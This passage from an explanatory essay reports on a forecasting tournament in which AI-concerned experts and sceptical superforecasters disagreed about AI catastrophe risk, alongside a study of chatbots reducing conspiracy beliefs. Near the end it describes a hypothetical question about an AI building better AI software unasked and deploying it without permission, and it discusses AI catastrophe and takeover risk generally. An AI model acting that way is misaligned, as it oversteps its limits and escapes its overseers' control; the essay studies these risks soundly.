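If these researchers changed their minds, the median concerned participant would lower their estimate from 25% to 6%. The median sceptic's estimate wouldn't move at all. One sceptic explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently and weren't convincing now, so there was no obvious reason to follow them if they changed their minds. The sceptics cared much more about whether superforecasters would become worried. For each camp, the most informative question about the years before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds.

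Rosenberg and colleagues think the participants weren't just proposing to copy their friends. They probably assumed that if people they trusted changed their minds, there would be a good reason. That is still deference, and it helps explain why neither camp gave much weight to the other's opinion. A sceptic could have moved a long way without accepting any of the arguments, just by thinking that 11 well-informed people who said 20% probably had a good reason. Both camps instead wanted to be convinced by the arguments, which they had already heard.

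Each camp had some reason to trust its own members. The superforecasters had proved they could predict the near future, though nobody has shown that this skill extends to 2100. The concerned participants knew more about AI, and several also had good forecasting records. To an outsider, this is a disagreement between two kinds of expertise, neither of which has yet been tested on this question.

### Two ways to multiply

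The camps agreed about more than their headline numbers suggest. Both thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95% of economically important mental tasks. They also gave similar odds that AI would sooner or later do something terrible. The researchers asked about a group of bad outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a severe fall in human well-being, over the next thousand years. The medians were:

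| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

(The columns don't add up to exactly 100% because each figure is a separate median.)

The concerned participants expected the danger to come soon or not at all, while the sceptics thought the risk was spread over centuries. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Many sceptics found even their own estimates alarming, and one said that a 1% risk was high.

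The two groups agreed on a thousand-year question that included outcomes much milder than extinction. But when the researchers asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100, the groups' medians were 32% and 1%.

Teshi, a concerned participant, noticed that sceptics list the things that would have to go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, while concerned participants do the same with the things that would have to go right for humanity to survive. The two methods can give very different answers. To use invented numbers, if five things have to go wrong and each has a 30% chance, the risk of extinction is about 0.2%. If five things have to go right and each has an 80% chance, the chance of survival is about 33%, so the risk of extinction is about 67%.

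Anybody can follow both sums, but understanding them doesn't tell you which list is right. That depends on what happens by default when people build very capable AI. The concerned camp thought of the large animals that disappeared after humans arrived, and the sceptics thought of predicted upheavals that came slowly or not at all. The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments in general, because they have often been wrong.

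A concerned participant might say that the sceptics could repeat the argument about instrumental convergence without seeing how strong it is, much as van Inwagen thought Lewis missed something about free will. The sceptics could reply that the concerned participants didn't see how much the many failed predictions matter. Both may be right about each other, but neither side can use this to show that the other is wrong about AI.

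The estimates were also rather unstable. One question was whether AIs would kill large and growing numbers of people in two separate incidents by 2030. Concerned participants' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe if this happened was 37% when they spent ten minutes on the question, but 17% when they spent an hour. Perhaps they had come to think such disasters would frighten governments into acting.

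### Eight minutes with a chatbot

Explanation sometimes changes people's minds, even about things they care about. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. Participants rated their belief from 0 to 100, then chatted with GPT-4 Turbo, a leading model at the time. The researchers gave the chatbot each person's reasons and told it to argue against the theory. A comparison group chatted with it about something unrelated. The conversations averaged 8.4 minutes.

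Belief fell by about 20%, for example from 80 to 64, and was still lower two months later. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues published corrected data, with a sample of 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and both results held. Most people still believed their theory afterwards. In the original data from the first of the two experiments, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the comparison group. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, reports a similar effect for theories about Jews.

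The chatbot started from what the listener already thought, as the boy's father did when he asked what happens when a wire goes wrong. Suppose a man believes that somebody blew up the World Trade Center because burning jet fuel isn't hot enough to melt steel. He needs to hear that steel loses about half its strength far below its melting point. A general lecture on conspiracy theories won't help him. He takes the fact about steel on the chatbot's word, but he can see for himself that a building might fall if its frame weakens.

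Costello told Neuroscience News that the chatbot gave page-long, highly detailed accounts of why a theory was false in every round. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the claims as true and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. So facts probably explain much of why people changed their minds. Trust seems to have mattered too, because people who trusted AI and public institutions more changed their minds more, though even those with very little trust in AI changed theirs somewhat.

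In a separate experiment, reported in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, people moved further towards their opponent's position when they believed they were facing an AI than when they believed they were facing a human. This is only a correlation, and people may have decided their opponent was an AI because they were losing the argument.

Costello and colleagues measured belief, not understanding. Some participants may have grasped why the theory failed, while others may have just accepted the word of a well-informed source. Separating the effect of the facts from the effect of trust would require comparing this chatbot with an equally trusted one that used no facts, which the 2024 experiments didn't do.

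The two camps on AI already had patient, personal explanations. For eight weeks people answered each other's actual objections, on the forum and face to face. The better explanation of the difference is that the chatbot could usually point to facts that settled the matter, such as how steel behaves in a fire, but nobody can look up whether people will be able to control a superintelligence. Many believers in conspiracy theories may also never have seen a detailed answer to their own reasons, whereas the institute had picked people who already argued their side well.

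The contrast is also less sharp than it looks, because the concerned camp's median fell by a fifth too, from 25% to 20%. The institute's project had no comparison group to show whether explanation had caused the drop.

### Forecasts that changed after events

People seem to be poor at predicting what will change their minds. The concerned participants who became less worried in 2023 had not expected to. When asked about particular government policies, they mostly said that these wouldn't change their estimates much, but several later lowered their estimates because politicians had started paying attention.

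Events have since changed other forecasts. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", moved its forecast dates much earlier in its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026. The update's forecasters all now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow progress considerably. Previously, even the one who expected it soonest gave only even odds that it would come before 2029. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. The same month, Nextgov/FCW reported in "'I was seriously wrong'" that the forecasting group Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

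Going by these accounts, the forecasters changed their views because of what AI had done, not because someone had finally explained an old argument well enough. But an event may also help people understand an argument they had known for years. A student who watches two carts push each other apart gets evidence for Newton's third law and may also understand it better.

These are dates for advanced AI, though, not odds of catastrophe. A sceptic could accept that superhuman AI will arrive in 2028 and still think that killing everyone is hard and that people will keep AI under control. An early date mainly weakens the argument that 2100 is too soon.

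The answers from 2023 suggest that progress in AI alone wouldn't bring the camps closer to agreement. In one of the 33 questions, an AI writes software better than itself at writing AI software by 2030, without being asked, and puts it to use without permission. If that happened, the median concerned participant would put the risk of catastrophe at 30%, and the median sceptic at 0.21%. In another, AI solves new mathematical problems. The concerned camp gave this a 10% chance by 2030 and the sceptics 20%. The median sceptic would put the risk of catastrophe at 0.12% if it happened and 0.10% if it didn't. AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis, well before 2030. The concerned participants were bad at predicting their own reactions to new policies, so the sceptics may also have reacted differently from how they expected. The institute could find out by asking them again.
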